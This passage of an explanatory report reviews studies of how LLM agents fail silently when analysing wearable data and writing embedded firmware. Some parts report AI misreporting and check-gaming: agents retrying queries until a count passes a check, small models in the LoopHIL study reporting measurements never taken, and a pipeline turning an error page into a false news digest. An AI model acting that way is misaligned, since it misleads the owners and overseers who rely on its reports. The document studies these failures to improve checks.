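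RADAR reduced the share of delivered answers with wrong transformations from 12.4% to 3.7%. Scope or selection errors fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%, and they made up more than half of the remaining silent errors.

The likely reason is that RADAR compares each operation with the data, and a wrong selection can still fit the data. If a wearer asks for their average sleep "last week", the program could use the last seven nights or the nights from Monday to Sunday. Both filters match real rows, and a complete list of dates would contain both periods. Only the wearer knows which period they meant. Yan and colleagues deliberately leave this kind of interpretation to the language model.

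More checks of the same type would probably not help much. A program can at least label the result with the data it used, for instance "average of seven nights, 24 to 30 November, watch only". An owner who cannot read code may still notice that these are the wrong nights.

### When a data service ignores part of the request

Even a correctly chosen filter may have no effect. Programs usually fetch data through an *API*, an interface that accepts requests and returns results. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent requests with plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs. Eleven of them answered at least one such request as if nothing were wrong:

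- Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for all records. ChEMBL, a chemistry database, returned 2,921,148 where the correct count was 4,225, an error by a factor of 691.
- Three ignored a correctly named filter when its value contained a typo.
- Six of the 14 that the team could test for this returned fewer records per page than requested, without an error.

None of these services supplies wearable data, but the same faults would be as harmful there. If a sensor API returned at most 1,000 records, the response to a request for a day's 1,440 minute-by-minute readings would omit everything after 4:40 p.m.

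Another test is especially relevant because sensor requests nearly always include dates. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation with the wrong date format for iNaturalist, a service for wildlife sightings. The service ignored the dates, and 97.1% of the agents' answers were wrong. The harness can detect this error by repeating the request with a different date. If the count stays the same, the filter had no effect. With this check, wrong answers fell to 20.0% of runs, but only 2.9% of runs gave a correct answer. In the rest, the agents gave no count.

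### Why blocking worked better than advice

Dip and colleagues built test services with known answers to measure how agents respond to a detected fault. Agents running on seven open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120b, had to count how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. The service returned a wrong count with a normal success code, for example because it had dropped the last condition.

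The harness looked for such faults with simple arithmetic. Take a sleep record of 90 nights and a request for the number of nights shorter than six hours. The short nights and the others must add up to the total:

N(short) + N(not short) = N(all)

If the service ignores the filter, it returns 90 for the first count, so the sum exceeds 90 if the second count is above zero. The harness sends the additional requests itself, without needing the correct answer or a second language model.

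| What happened when the check failed | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| There was no check | 74.0% |
| The harness warned the agent | 70.1% |
| The harness warned the agent, and the prompt allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| The harness withheld the count | 1.7% |

The warning alone hardly helped, although the agents reacted to it. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. With an earlier version of the check, the agents still reported the suspect count in 64.4% of runs with a warning.

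Letting agents decline to give a number made more difference than any other change to the prompt, but it worked only in combination with a failed check. When the prompt urged caution and let agents decline but gave no evidence of a fault, 73.3% of answers were wrong. Even with both the failed check and permission to decline, the share of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59%, depending on the model.

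Blocking is more reliable because it doesn't leave the handling of a suspect number to the model. SilentGuard, the full system, removes the suspect count from the response and accepts a number as the final answer only if it has passed the check. When the harness rejected the count but left it visible, up to 24.8% of a model's answers were still wrong. Agents often kept changing the query until some other count passed.

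Blocking also requires good evidence. Dip and colleagues had another language model judge the results, and the harness blocked any that the model flagged. This left 70.8% of answers wrong without the additional counts and 6.1% with them.

Newer models also made these errors. GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers in 89.4% of faulty runs without a check, 11.3% with a warning and 2.3% with a warning and permission. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 59.0%, 63.2% and 45.1%, so not every recent model can be relied on to use a warning sensibly. Withholding the count reduced the rate to 1.4% or less for both models.

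The drawback of SilentGuard is that the user often gets no answer. Under faults, it lowered the share of correct answers from 16.4% to 2.4%, because it also withheld counts that an agent might have found another way. On six new kinds of fault, which the team devised after finalising the method, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%. Some of these faults distort all the counts consistently, so the counts still add up. Another version tried to repair the count a different way, and in 49 of the 216 test cases it returned a wrong number marked as verified.

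### A right answer from a wrong calculation

A program that adds phone and watch steps counts the same steps twice when someone carries both devices, but its total is correct on days when the phone stays in a drawer. If the test data comes only from such days, the program gets every answer right. A *trace audit* can still find the mistake because it covers the recorded calculation as well as the result.

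*Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) sets out seven conditions for a sound record. The record must state the calculation explicitly, in a form that a computer can run, and use only tables and columns that exist. The operations must match what the user asked for, and repeating them on the same data must give the same result. The reported answer must follow from that result, and a reviewer must be able to inspect the calculation and its assumptions.

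The paper tests some of these conditions on 100 database questions, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and three styles of prompt. In this deliberately simple setup, the model answered only 20 to 24 questions correctly. Between 45.8% and 59.1% of those correct answers came from queries that failed the audit, which looks for faults such as a missing filter or a wrong join.

These percentages are rough. With the plainest prompt, 11 of 20 correct answers failed the automated check, which gives a 95% interval of 31.5% to 76.9%. The checker also rejects some valid queries because it cannot establish that they are equivalent to the reference query. The true share of wrong calculations is therefore probably lower, but the study shows that a correct answer is weak evidence of a correct method. Passing tests is similarly weak evidence of security. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and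 colleagues (2026) confirmed 170 code repairs by GPT-4o-mini agents that passed the available tests but left or introduced security flaws.

One of the three prompts had the model write an *execution contract* before the query, listing the tables, filters and operations the query would use. The results were too uncertain to show whether this reduced errors, but a contract gives a reviewer specific choices to check. For the heart-rate program, the contract could specify the wearer's local day, one device, no filled gaps and a minimum number of readings.

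A trace audit does not test whether the stored data is correct. If the zeros are already in the table, averaging all 1,440 entries is exactly what the owner asked for, and the program will return 45 every time. The readings therefore need checking as well as the calculation.

### What carries over to sensor programs

These audits and experiments used general data tasks, so their error rates do not show how often sensor programs fail. Several of the methods should still work for sensor programs.

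The case for blocking is the strongest because it depends on how agents treat a doubtful number, not on where it came from. Weaker models in the AskWearables study likewise reported a partial step total despite a warning beside it. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) argues more broadly that reliability should be a contract between the agent and the data system, not just a property of the model.

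A finished sensor program may contain no AI model, so the build agent has to write the blocking rule into the code. When too few readings arrive, the program should return "cannot be determined" instead of an average. That message must also reach the owner, or the failure will still go unnoticed.

RADAR's distinction between complete and partial evidence suits many tables of wearable data, which have short lists of devices, units or sleep stages. It is less useful for a raw ECG, where almost any voltage could appear, so a complete list of values would mean little. The number of readings, their timing and their range are the useful evidence there.

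The arithmetic check needs a change before it can handle sensor data. A night with no recorded duration belongs in neither the "short" nor the "not short" count, so the two counts would add up to fewer than 90 and the harness could withhold a correct answer. Dip and colleagues acknowledge that missing values require a third count. Gaps are common in wearable records, so leaving out this count would cause many false alarms.

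Sensor data also allows checks that an ordinary table does not, because readings arrive at a steady rate in real time. Suppose the chest patch records 200 readings a second for exactly 24 hours, or 17.28 million readings. A program that assumes 250 a second would calculate a recording length of 19.2 hours. Comparing this with the times the patch was switched on and off would reveal the error that turned a pulse of 60 into 75. Lost readings could also make the recording look too short, so the program should first look for gaps. If there are none, the assumed sampling rate is wrong.

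## Moving the program onto the device

On a workstation, the heartbeat program has gigabytes of memory and the whole recording on disk. To monitor the wearer's heart day and night, it has to run on the patch or on a small computer nearby. The patch usually contains a *microcontroller*, a chip with a slow processor and very little memory. Engineers typically write its program, the *firmware*, in C or C++. A *compiler* on the workstation turns the code into machine instructions, and a cable or radio link carries them to the chip.

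### What changes on a small device

Memory runs out first. The Arduino Uno, a popular hobby board, has 2 KB of working memory. A ten-second window of the ECG holds 2,000 readings, which take up about 4 KB at two bytes each, twice what the board has. The program therefore has to process readings as they arrive and keep only a short stretch. Neural networks also have to shrink, usually through *quantisation*, which replaces 32-bit numbers with 8-bit ones and cuts the model to about a quarter of its size.

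Familiar libraries such as SciPy don't run on a microcontroller. A neural network needs a small runtime such as TensorFlow Lite Micro, which supports only some of the usual operations. *From PyTorch to the NPU* (2026) reports that agents converted vision models well for common AI chips, but made more serious mistakes as the procedure became longer and less conventional.

Software can check many of these limits before installation. In *AutoMCU* (2026), the chip maker's conversion tool estimates each model's memory use and lists unsupported operations. The agents use these results to revise the model. Mismatches like those that ruined 18 of the 100 Jetson Nano runs are therefore fairly easy to catch.

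Wiring is harder to check. A microcontroller reads its sensors through numbered metal contacts called *pins*, and nothing in the code shows which sensor someone has connected to which pin. In *EmbedAgent* (2025), which tested programs in a simulator, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 65.1% of tasks with the correct circuit diagram and 53.1% without it.

Timing can also go wrong without an error message. *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices* (2026) describes a motion sensor that the device must read every 16 milliseconds without losing data. The chest patch has only 5 milliseconds between readings. Suppose the analysis takes 200 milliseconds of every second, and the program stores no readings during that time. The program then stores 160 readings a second but calculates the pulse as if there were 200. If the R-peaks fall outside the pauses, it again reports a pulse of 60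 as 75. The same code would give the right answer on a workstation, where the recording is already complete.

### Code that compiles but does not work

Wu, Tarkoma and Morabito (2025), in *Consolidating TinyML Lifecycle with Large Language Models*, tried to automate the whole move with GPT-4o. Their system, later named the Embedded ML Autopilot, had to put a small neural network on an Arduino Nano 33 BLE, a board with 256 KB of working memory. The network recognises fruit from the board's colour-sensor readings.

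The Autopilot prompted GPT-4o to write code to prepare the data, convert the model and run it on the board. It returned any errors to GPT-4o and allowed up to five attempts at each stage. Over 30 runs per stage, data preparation succeeded in 90%, model conversion in 100% and device code in 36.7%. A stage counted as successful if it finished without a compilation error or a failure of the language model, so the device code in some successful runs may not have recognised any fruit.

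Morabito and Wu (2025), in *When the Code Autopilot Breaks*, applied a stricter standard to the device code. It had to compile, run without errors, read the sensor and run the neural network. They also gave GPT-4o the same instructions in three layouts:

| Layout of the prompt | Device code that worked |
|---|---|
| Everything in JSON, a structured data format | 25% |
| Task in plain text, specifications and guidelines in JSON | 30% |
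| Guidelines moved to a separate Markdown block | 15% |

The layout with the lowest success rate also used the most tokens. Open models did worse. Phi-4 converted the model in 97% of runs but produced working device code in only 3%, and the best of the five, Codestral 22B, reached about 11%. All of these language models are now old, so their success rates are weak evidence about current ones. The gap between converting a model and writing the code around it is more informative, since conversion follows a standard procedure while device code has to fit a particular board and sensor.

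Most of the failures were easy to detect because the code did not compile. But in one case, the *sketch* (Arduino's term for a program) had the right structure and compiled. It called a routine to read the colour sensor but never ran the neural network, so the board could not identify the fruit.

In another case, a data-preparation script loaded and analysed the dataset, printed a success message and gave the location of its output file, but never wrote the file. The Autopilot moved on to the next step, which failed when it tried to open the missing file. If an earlier run had left a file with the same name, the next step could have used old data without any error. A harness can prevent this by checking that the file exists and is new. For the sketch, Morabito and Wu suggest checking that the code calls the neural network and watching how the board responds to simulated inputs.

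Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) counted the two kinds of failure separately in *Skilled AI Agents for Embedded and IoT Systems Development*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote firmware for 42 tasks on each of three boards, in a single pass without feedback. In some runs, the model received short notes on the boards and sensors. People then installed each program on real hardware and watched what it did. The table shows the first attempts at all 126 tasks.

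| Notes given to the model | Did not compile | Compiled but misbehaved | Worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 28 | 87 |
| Written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 35 | 84 |
| Written by human experts | 0 | 6 | 120 |

Without notes, over 70% of the programs that failed had compiled. The model-written notes reduced compilation errors, but more programs ran incorrectly. With the experts' notes, the model solved nearly every task, partly because the experts wrote the notes after seeing its failed programs for the same tasks.

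With five attempts and the experts' notes, only two tasks remained unsolved, and no code could have fixed either. In one, a 5-volt clock module made a 3.3-volt board unstable. The other used a type of rotary knob that has no standard for which direction counts as clockwise. Checking all the programs took about 100 hours of human work, which is a strong reason to automate the tests.

### Testing on a real board with the program's own messages

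AutoEmbed, one of the agents that failed with missing signals in the SE2 study, runs its tests on physical boards without a person watching. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoEmbed*, describe how it works:

1. The user enters the type of board, the attached parts and the pin for each one.
2. AutoEmbed finds a software library for each part and summarises its functions and examples for the language model, GPT-4o by default.
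3. The model writes the firmware and adds debug messages that report each step, such as "LED turned ON".
4. In the *compile loop*, it corrects the code until it compiles.
5. In the *flash loop*, AutoEmbed installs the firmware on the board and collects the messages. The language model checks whether the steps ran in the right order and did what the user asked. If not, the code goes back for correction.
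6. AutoEmbed removes the debug messages and installs the program again.

The flash loop can catch faults that a compiler cannot, but it relies on messages written by the same model that wrote the program. In the paper's example, a light should come on above 30°C, but the faulty program turns it off. The published log shows "LED turned OFF" at 32°C, so the check finds the mistake. However, the faulty code printed beside the log would turn the light off and report "LED turned ON", so its log would look correct.

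Yang and colleagues tested AutoEmbed on 355 tasks with 71 parts and four boards. It used library functions correctly 95.7% of the time and completed 86.5% of tasks. Both figures come from comparing the functions in the program with those in a reference solution, so neither directly measures whether the board worked correctly.

The system also leaves some work to people. If the user gives a wrong pin number, it goes straight into the program. Yang and colleagues recommend manual checks for connections that fail only occasionally. A board on a desk measures only what is around it, so a test there may never reach the conditions in which the program fails.

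### Letting the agent change the inputs

*EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the desk with a simulator that the agent can control. An *emulator* imitates the microcontroller one instruction at a time, so it runs exactly the same machine code as the real chip. The simulator also includes models of 41 parts, such as sensors and displays, and simulates circuits and wireless connections. The agent uses three commands. "Set" changes what a sensor measures, "do" triggers an event such as a button press, and "read" returns the state of a part. The agent can time each command to the millisecond.

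One task used a light sensor that measures either ultraviolet or ordinary light. The program had to switch between the two every second and report both. The agent wrote one wrong control bit, so the sensor never entered ultraviolet mode. What happened next depended on the feedback the agent had:

- **Compiler messages only.** The code compiled without errors, and the agent submitted it.
- **The program's text output.** The program repeatedly reported an ultraviolet value of 0 and an ordinary light value of 45,000. Zero is a normal ultraviolet reading indoors, so the agent concluded that the program worked.
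- **Control of the inputs.** The agent set the ultraviolet level to 1,500. The program still reported 0, which could no longer be right. The agent found the wrong bit, corrected it and confirmed that the program now reported 1,500.

Zhao and colleagues repeated this comparison in 14,352 runs, using eight models on 598 tasks. The tasks covered six combinations of board and programming framework. Hidden tests changed the inputs at set times and checked the states of the parts as well as the program's messages.

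| Feedback during development | Programs that passed |
|---|---|
| Compiler messages only | 79.9% |
| Also the running program's text output | 80.8% |
| Also control of inputs and inspection of parts | 89.1% |

When agents saw only compiler messages, 99.7% of their programs compiled, but 19.9% of those failed the hidden tests. Adding text output raised the pass rate by 0.9 percentage points. It helped agents fix 7.1% of the tasks, but they failed another 6.1% that they had passed without it, often because unchanging readings misled them. Giving agents control of the inputs raised the pass rate for every model on every board.

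The gains were largest for sensors that produce a varying voltage. Among tasks of this type that had failed with compiler messages only, 29% passed with text output and 83% with control of the inputs. The difference was smaller for tasks that involved a network connection (21% and 27%), because messages from the other end of the connection already gave the agent useful information. Many of the repaired bugs were reversed thresholds or pins, which show up only when a reading crosses the threshold.

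Working longer did little to make up for limited feedback. In the 30 steps after a program first compiled, the pass rate rose by 4.5 percentage points with compiler messages, 9.5 with text output and 18.2 with full control. GPT-6 Luna, a small model, passed 89.0% of tasks with full control at about a quarter of a cent per task. Grok 4.6 passed 89.5% with only a compiler, at 7.5 cents per task. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest pass rate, 98.2%, but it also helped build the tasks and the simulated parts, which may have given it an advantage.

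Zhao and colleagues then used their hidden tests to check two common ways of approving firmware. Of the programs approved because they compiled, 29.0% to 38.7% were broken, depending on the board. Of those approved by AutoEmbed's check of the program's own messages, 24.9% to 37.6% were broken. The paper sometimes describes these figures as the share of broken programs that the checks accept, which is a different quantity, since a compile check accepts every broken program that compiles.

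Code that sets the wrong control bit still compiles, because a compiler only checks that the code follows the rules of the language. A debug message shows that the program reached a certain line, but not that the pin changed or the sensor switched modes. Even an accurate message may report only the branch that runs when the room is quiet.

In the same study, AutoEmbed passed between 67% and 82% of the Arduino tasks, depending on the language model. With the same models, a general coding agent that had only a compiler passed between 81% and 95%. AutoEmbed followed fixed steps, while the general agent could search the project files freely. AutoEmbed's tests on a real board did not make up for that disadvantage.

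### Which tests the agent thinks of

Controlling the inputs helps only if the agent tries the right ones and notices the result. Zhao and colleagues examined 501 runs that failed even though the agent had full control of the inputs. In 96.8% of them, the agent had tested its program with changed inputs. In 43.1%, the bug was visible in the simulator's output, but the agent overlooked it. In another 34.9%, the agent had tried only normal inputs and missed the case that failed. Most of the rest ran out of steps or money.

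*Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with programs that control equipment. In a *closed loop*, the program's actions affect its next sensor readings, as when it starts a pump and the water level rises. The researchers simulated an ESP32, a common microcontroller, and the tanks and heaters it controlled.

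In the simplest task, the program must start a pump when the water level falls below 30 and stop it above 80. Between those levels, it must leave the pump as it is. If a reading is garbled or none arrives for more than a second, it must switch the pump off. An agent might test levels of 20 and 90, see the right response and submit the program without checking what happens at 50 or when the readings stop.

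A harder task shows why testing single readings is not enough. A heater must come on below 47°C and go off above 52°C, and the chamber must never pass 56°C. Because the chamber responds with a delay, its temperature can keep rising after the heater goes off. A program can react correctly to each reading and still overheat the chamber, so it has to switch the heater off early when the temperature is climbing.

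In the main experiment, the agent received a plain-text description, wrote its own tests and could submit only once. Each model tried five tasks three times. GPT-5.4 passed 14 of 15 runs, and GPT-5.4-mini passed 8. Qwen3.5-27B passed 9, even though it ran on a single graphics card. The samples are small, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.4's pass rate runs from 70% to 99%.

Writing and running tests did not always help. GPT-5.4-mini passed 8 of 15 runs with testing tools and 10 when it had to submit without them, although chance could explain the difference. A larger Qwen model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, could often repair faults that the harness detected but rarely found them itself. It passed 4 of 15 runs with its own tests, 8 when the harness reported only whether a submission had passed, and 10 when the harness also gave details of the failure.

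The hidden tests covered only requirements in the description that the agent had read. The chest patch's owner or manufacturer could likewise specify the awkward cases in advance, such as a loose electrode, an irregular heartbeat or a ten-second gap, so that the agent would not have to think of them.

### What a simulator leaves out

Simulated tests are useful only if real hardware behaves the same way. To check this, Zhao and colleagues chose 30 tasks and, for each, took one program that had passed in simulation and one that had failed. They wired up the circuits and ran all 60 programs on physical boards. The results matched the simulator's in 59 cases (98.3%), and all 30 programs that had passed in simulation also worked on the boards.

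The one mismatch involved an electronic compass. According to its data sheet, the chip holds back new readings until the program has read all three axes. The program read only two, so its heading froze in the simulator, which correctly followed the data sheet. The program worked on the board because the board had a cheaper copy of the chip without this rule.

The 60 programs came in pairs from the same tasks, and the 95% interval for the agreement is roughly 91% to 99.7%. The comparison covers programs for common parts, tested briefly on a bench. It shows that the simulator reproduces coding mistakes well, but not whether a heartbeat program works on a moving person.

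Real signals contain noise, which simulated signals may lack or misrepresent. *HybridSim* (2026) used simulated radar signals to train models that recognise human activities. Models trained on noise-free signals reached 72.8% accuracy, compared with 90.5% when the simulator added a fixed amount of noise and 92.1% when it learned the amount from real measurements. Unrealistic noise can also make tests misleading. For example, a threshold that finds every beat in a clean ECG may count muscle activity as beats in a real one. An agent could reduce this risk by playing real recordings through the simulated sensor.

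*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) points out that many simulators use simple random noise of constant strength, whereas real noise often depends on the surroundings. It also notes that a sensor's position strongly affects its readings. If the wearer sticks the patch on at an angle, the R-peaks can shrink or even point downwards, and a program that looks for tall upward spikes may miss them. Electrodes can also dry out and adhesive can loosen over days of wear, which a short bench test cannot show. García-Carrasco and colleagues add that only real hardware fully reveals irregular sensor timing, communication delays and faults during start-up.

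Radio links have a similar problem, because the devices at both ends have to agree. In *LoopHIL*, a timer that is off by half a percent causes no error on the sending device, but the receiver rejects its packets. Six models completed 54% of the radio tasks with only general coding tools and the connected hardware, and 79% with LoopHIL's measuring tools, checks and expert notes. The two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, sometimes reported results they had never measured. This happened in seven of the 24 runs without LoopHIL and four of the 24 with it, so the researchers checked every result against the hardware themselves.

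Battery life depends on how much current the real device draws, and saving power can break a working program. In the LoopHIL study, agents had to build the hardest of the radio links and then reduce the sending device's power use. Five of the six runs that measured power cut it by 19% to 96%, mainly by letting the processor sleep. But with this extra goal, the share of runs using LoopHIL that completed the whole task fell from 83% to 17%. The extra work used up time, and some changes shifted the timing beyond what the receiver could tolerate. On the chest patch, a processor that woke slightly late for each reading would again distort the pulse.

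## Running the program for months without supervision

Even if the heartbeat program reaches the patch intact and reports the right pulse on its first day, it may be wrong six months later without any change to its code. In that time, the sensor can age, the vendor can update the firmware, and the wearer can buy a new phone or start a medicine that slows the heart. The tests before installation could not cover these changes.

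### Drift too slow for an alarm

A thermometer that gains 0.05 degrees a week reads 1 degree too high after 20 weeks. If the program raises an alarm when consecutive readings differ by half a degree, this drift never triggers it, because readings taken a minute apart drift by only about 0.000005 degrees. Comparing weekly averages against the same limit doesn't help either, because the drift changes them by only 0.05 degrees a week.

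A moving baseline also misses slow drift, because the average of the past four weeks drifts along with the sensor and stays only about 0.1 degrees behind it. With the first week as a fixed baseline, the difference would reach half a degree after ten weeks. However, the real temperature also changes over that time, so the seasons would set off this alarm too. To separate drift from weather, the owner needs a second source, such as another thermometer in the same room or a glass of melting ice, which stays at 0°C. A different type of thermometer is better, because two of the same model may drift together.

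Sensor drift is hardest to detect when the program also controls the heating. If the target is 20 degrees and the sensor gradually comes to read one degree too high, the program will keep the reading at 20 while the room cools to 19. The logged temperature stays steady, so no analysis of that sensor's readings alone can reveal the fault.

Changes in the wearer's habits can cause a program to misinterpret correct readings. For example, a program might take the lowest pulse between two and four in the morning as the resting heart rate. If the wearer starts working nights, that figure jumps, even though neither the sensor nor the wearer's heart has changed.

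### When the vendor changes the calculation

Wearables usually provide processed figures, such as minutes of exercise, and the vendor can change the processing at any time. Sturrock, Moineddin and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of software and hardware version on Apple Watch activity measurement*, compared the week before with the week after 532 major software updates on 250 people's watches.

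| watchOS update | Change in recorded exercise minutes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 | +1% | −6% to +9% |
| 6 to 7 | −8% | −14% to −1% |
| 7 to 8 | +13% | +6% to +19% |
| 8 to 9 | −9% | −14% to −3% |

People might have exercised differently in those weeks for other reasons, so the researchers also compared exercise between two weeks that both came before each update. They found no clear change before the last two updates. Before the update to watchOS 7, exercise had risen by 10%, so part of the later fall may be a return to normal. Switching to a different watch made no difference on average, but the study pooled all models, which could hide the effect of any one model.

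If the effects last, a wearer with a steady 50 minutes a day would see about 56 minutes after the update to watchOS 8 and 51 after the next one. A program that tracks fitness would report an improvement and then a decline, neither of which happened. Apple's health records include the software version beside each heart-rate measurement, which Sturrock and colleagues used to date the updates. A sensor program can read the same field and start a new baseline when the version changes.

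Other vendors do the same. In April 2015, Fitbit began counting "active minutes" only for activity that lasted at least ten minutes. *Validation of the Fitbit Zip for monitoring physical activity among free-living adolescents* identified the change after the Fitbit's agreement with a research-grade device changed sharply between groups of participants. An owner without a second device would have had nothing to compare the Fitbit's readings with. Manufacturers often give no notice of such changes, according to *Assessment of Wrist-Worn Activity Tracker Accuracy for Measuring Sedentary Behavior in Outpatients*.

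Historical sensor data can change between downloads. Beiwe's *Exporting the same data from a wearable twice* compares two exports of one person's Apple Watch heart-rate variability, a measure of how much the time between heartbeats varies. The exports, made in September 2020 and April 2021, shared 640 days of data that should have been identical. The averages were close, at 52 and 55 milliseconds, but the variance fell from 1,240 to 572, and the correlation between the two versions was only 0.67. The post gives a change in the vendor's algorithm as the suspected cause, but does not rule out the app that made the exports. A program can guard against this by keeping a dated copy of the data it receives and occasionally downloading an old month again.

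A new device can also make a check unreliable after it has worked for years. Michalak (2026) reports that the Apple Watch Series 12 measures heart rate every five seconds. Suppose a program accepts any day with at least 200 readings. An older watch that takes a reading every five or six minutes needs about 19 hours to reach 200. If the new watch stores every measurement, it reaches 200 in 17 minutes, so the program would accept a day when the watch was hardly worn. Counting the minutes that contain a reading, instead of the readings themselves, would avoid the error.

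Researchers have more protection than ordinary owners. Oura lets them freeze its rings' firmware during a study and announces major updates months ahead, according to *Revisiting customized algorithms for research grade devices*. The paper also recommends running the old and new algorithms on the same people to see how much the figures change.

### When access to the data ends

On 2 November 2026, Google switched off the Fitbit Web API, which many programs had used to fetch their users' data. The status log in *Fitbit Is Becoming Google Health API* (2026), by Validic, a company that passes wearable data to health organisations, records a "definitive" shutdown date of 30 September, then 30 October, and finally 2 November. Fitbit's own notice still gave 30 October.

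After the shutdown, every request returns the error code 410, "Gone". A program that treats any failed request as "no new data" will hide this clear signal. A build agent might add that behaviour when it repairs a crash caused by the error.

The program needs more than a new web address. According to Google's migration guide, the old access tokens do not carry over, so each user has to consent again. An agent could write the new code in minutes, but it cannot consent for the wearer. User identifiers and data formats also change, and users who switch late may have a gap in their data that the program must fill afterwards. Validic's log also lists a security assessment of four to six weeks, with a limit of 100 connected users until it is complete. In June, the log recorded a bug that made step counts in the new service differ from those in the app.

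Permissions can also shrink without causing an error. In iOS 27, a user who connects a health app can share either all recorded data or only the past 30 days, and both options include future data. The developer forum thread *iOS 27 Health permissions* points out that data limited to 30 days looks the same as data from a new watch owner with a short history. A reply names a function that returns the earliest date the app may read, which at least lets the program detect the limit.

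### Twenty-two silent failures in eight weeks

The most detailed record of failures after launch covers a personal assistant, not sensor software. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes the assistant, which has run on a single Mac since March 2026. About 40 scheduled jobs collect material, analyse it with language models and send digests to the owner by WhatsApp and Discord.

Between April and June, the system had 22 silent incidents, in which something failed while the automated indicators showed no problem. The failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system's 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and 827 other checks kept passing during most of the incidents. The owner found about 70% of the failures by reading the output and noticing, for instance, that a digest looked shallow or had not arrived. These figures somewhat understate the tests'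 usefulness, because faults the tests caught never became silent incidents and so weren't counted.

Wu sorted the incidents by how each error escaped attention:

| Class | What happens | Example | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment quirks | Correct code runs on a computer that behaves unexpectedly | A monitoring script died on a badly encoded character and stayed dead for a week | 1, plus 6 smaller events |
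| Wrong assumptions | The code relies on a format or location that does not hold in practice | A model left out one line, which shifted every later field | 4 |
| Swallowed errors | One layer of software drops an error or its cause | The owner saw "Bad Gateway", but the real cause was a used-up free quota | 5 |
| Fabrication | The system turns an error into a believable false report | An error page became a news story | 4 |
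| Omissions and blind spots | Someone skips a step, or the diagnostic tool itself fails | A finished and tested job never ran because nobody had scheduled it | 8 |

The 60-day failure was in a backup to an external disk. macOS was denying access both to the backup job and to the tools the owner used to investigate. Those tools returned empty output, which the system recorded as normal. Similarly, an iPhone app without permission to read heart-rate data receives only an empty record.

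In the 13-hour failure, the agent accidentally used a reserved filename, HEARTBEAT.md, for some notes. Because the file was no longer empty, the software switched to a mode that instructed the model to reply with a short acknowledgement if nothing needed attention. Another component deleted these acknowledgements before they were sent. The owner therefore got no reply to any message, although every part worked as designed.

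### How an error page became a news story

The news story came from a nightly job that looks for themes across the owner's notes. It took four steps:

1. A malformed character in a scraped text cut a request to the language model short, and the server answered with error 400.
2. The program's logging function wrote the error to the same output channel as the results, so the program saved "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" as if it were a summary of the notes.
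3. A second request asked a language model to find patterns in the saved summaries. Faced with a series of error messages, it wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face is a website that hosts AI models.)
4. The system sent the analysis to the owner as a routine digest.

Wu calls this behaviour *fail-plausible*, meaning that the system turns an internal error into coherent but false output. The most important fix was a single instruction that sent log messages to a separate channel. Telling the model not to invent facts was only a final safeguard.

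Ordinary code can fabricate output without a language model. When the model failed in a weekly review job, backup code sent leftover headings as the review and recorded that the model had run. A sensor program can make a similar error by reporting the last known pulse as a new reading. The risk grows if a language model then writes the wearer's weekly summary. It might tell the wearer that an average pulse of 45 shows good fitness, when missing readings stored as zeros had lowered the average.

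The study covers one system and one owner. The owner and Claude, which helped to build the system, classified the incidents with no independent check. The count omits failures that were still silent when the study ended, so the true range of durations is unknown. The frequencies are therefore weak evidence about other systems, but the mechanisms are ordinary enough that they could also occur in sensor software. The 70% figure is the least likely to apply there, because a reader can tell that a digest is shallow, but someone wearing a sensor can't feel whether a pulse reading of 75 should be 60.

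### What each kind of check can find

Conventional monitoring would miss many of these failures. As *FailureAtlas* (2026) explains, a monitor usually counts a request as successful if it returns the normal status code within a reasonable time, whatever the answer contains. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a study of seven kinds of failure in deployed agents, in which no standard metric detected more than two. A sensor program needs several checks because each has a different gap:

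| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Freshness: the age of the newest reading | A dead battery, a lapsed permission, a closed service | Wrong values that arrive on time |
| Coverage: the share of expected readings that arrived | Partial gaps | Gaps that the device fills with plausible values |
| Known input: a stored recording with a known answer | A faulty change to the program or its libraries | Sensor drift, because the recording bypasses the sensor |
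| Declared against actual state: a list of devices, versions and jobs, compared with what is running | A replaced watch, new firmware, a job that nobody scheduled | Anything that is not on the list |
| Sabotage: a deliberate fault | A monitor or alarm that no longer works | Faults that nobody thinks of staging |

Wu's system shows why monitors need testing too. The software that ran the checks looked for their code in one field of a file, but 67 checks had their code in another, so for months it ran empty instructions for those checks and recorded each as a pass. The owner discovered this only after deliberately breaking something to test a new check, which did not report the fault. The equivalent test for the chest patch is to pull off an electrode and see whether a message reaches the wearer's phone.

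The message also needs a route that does not depend on the broken part. When the component that delivered the assistant's messages went down, three alarms failed. A quiet-hours filter blocked one, another wrote only to a log, and a restart script reported success without checking. A home sensor would have the same flaw if it used Wi-Fi to report a dead Wi-Fi connection.

Comparing the declared state with the actual state would have found the job that nobody had scheduled. Wu's system makes this comparison at every audit. An early version also corrected the differences it found, but a bug in that version created duplicate schedule entries three times. The owner then limited audits to reporting.

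Wu also examined 15 of the incidents to see whether the checks already in place could have prevented them. Those checks could not have fully prevented any of the incidents and would have given a partial warning of only two. In 12 cases, no check had ever covered that kind of fault. The checks added afterwards blocked at least half of the failures of the same kind in 13 of the 15 cases (87%). These figures are the owner's own assessments, not the results of a controlled test.

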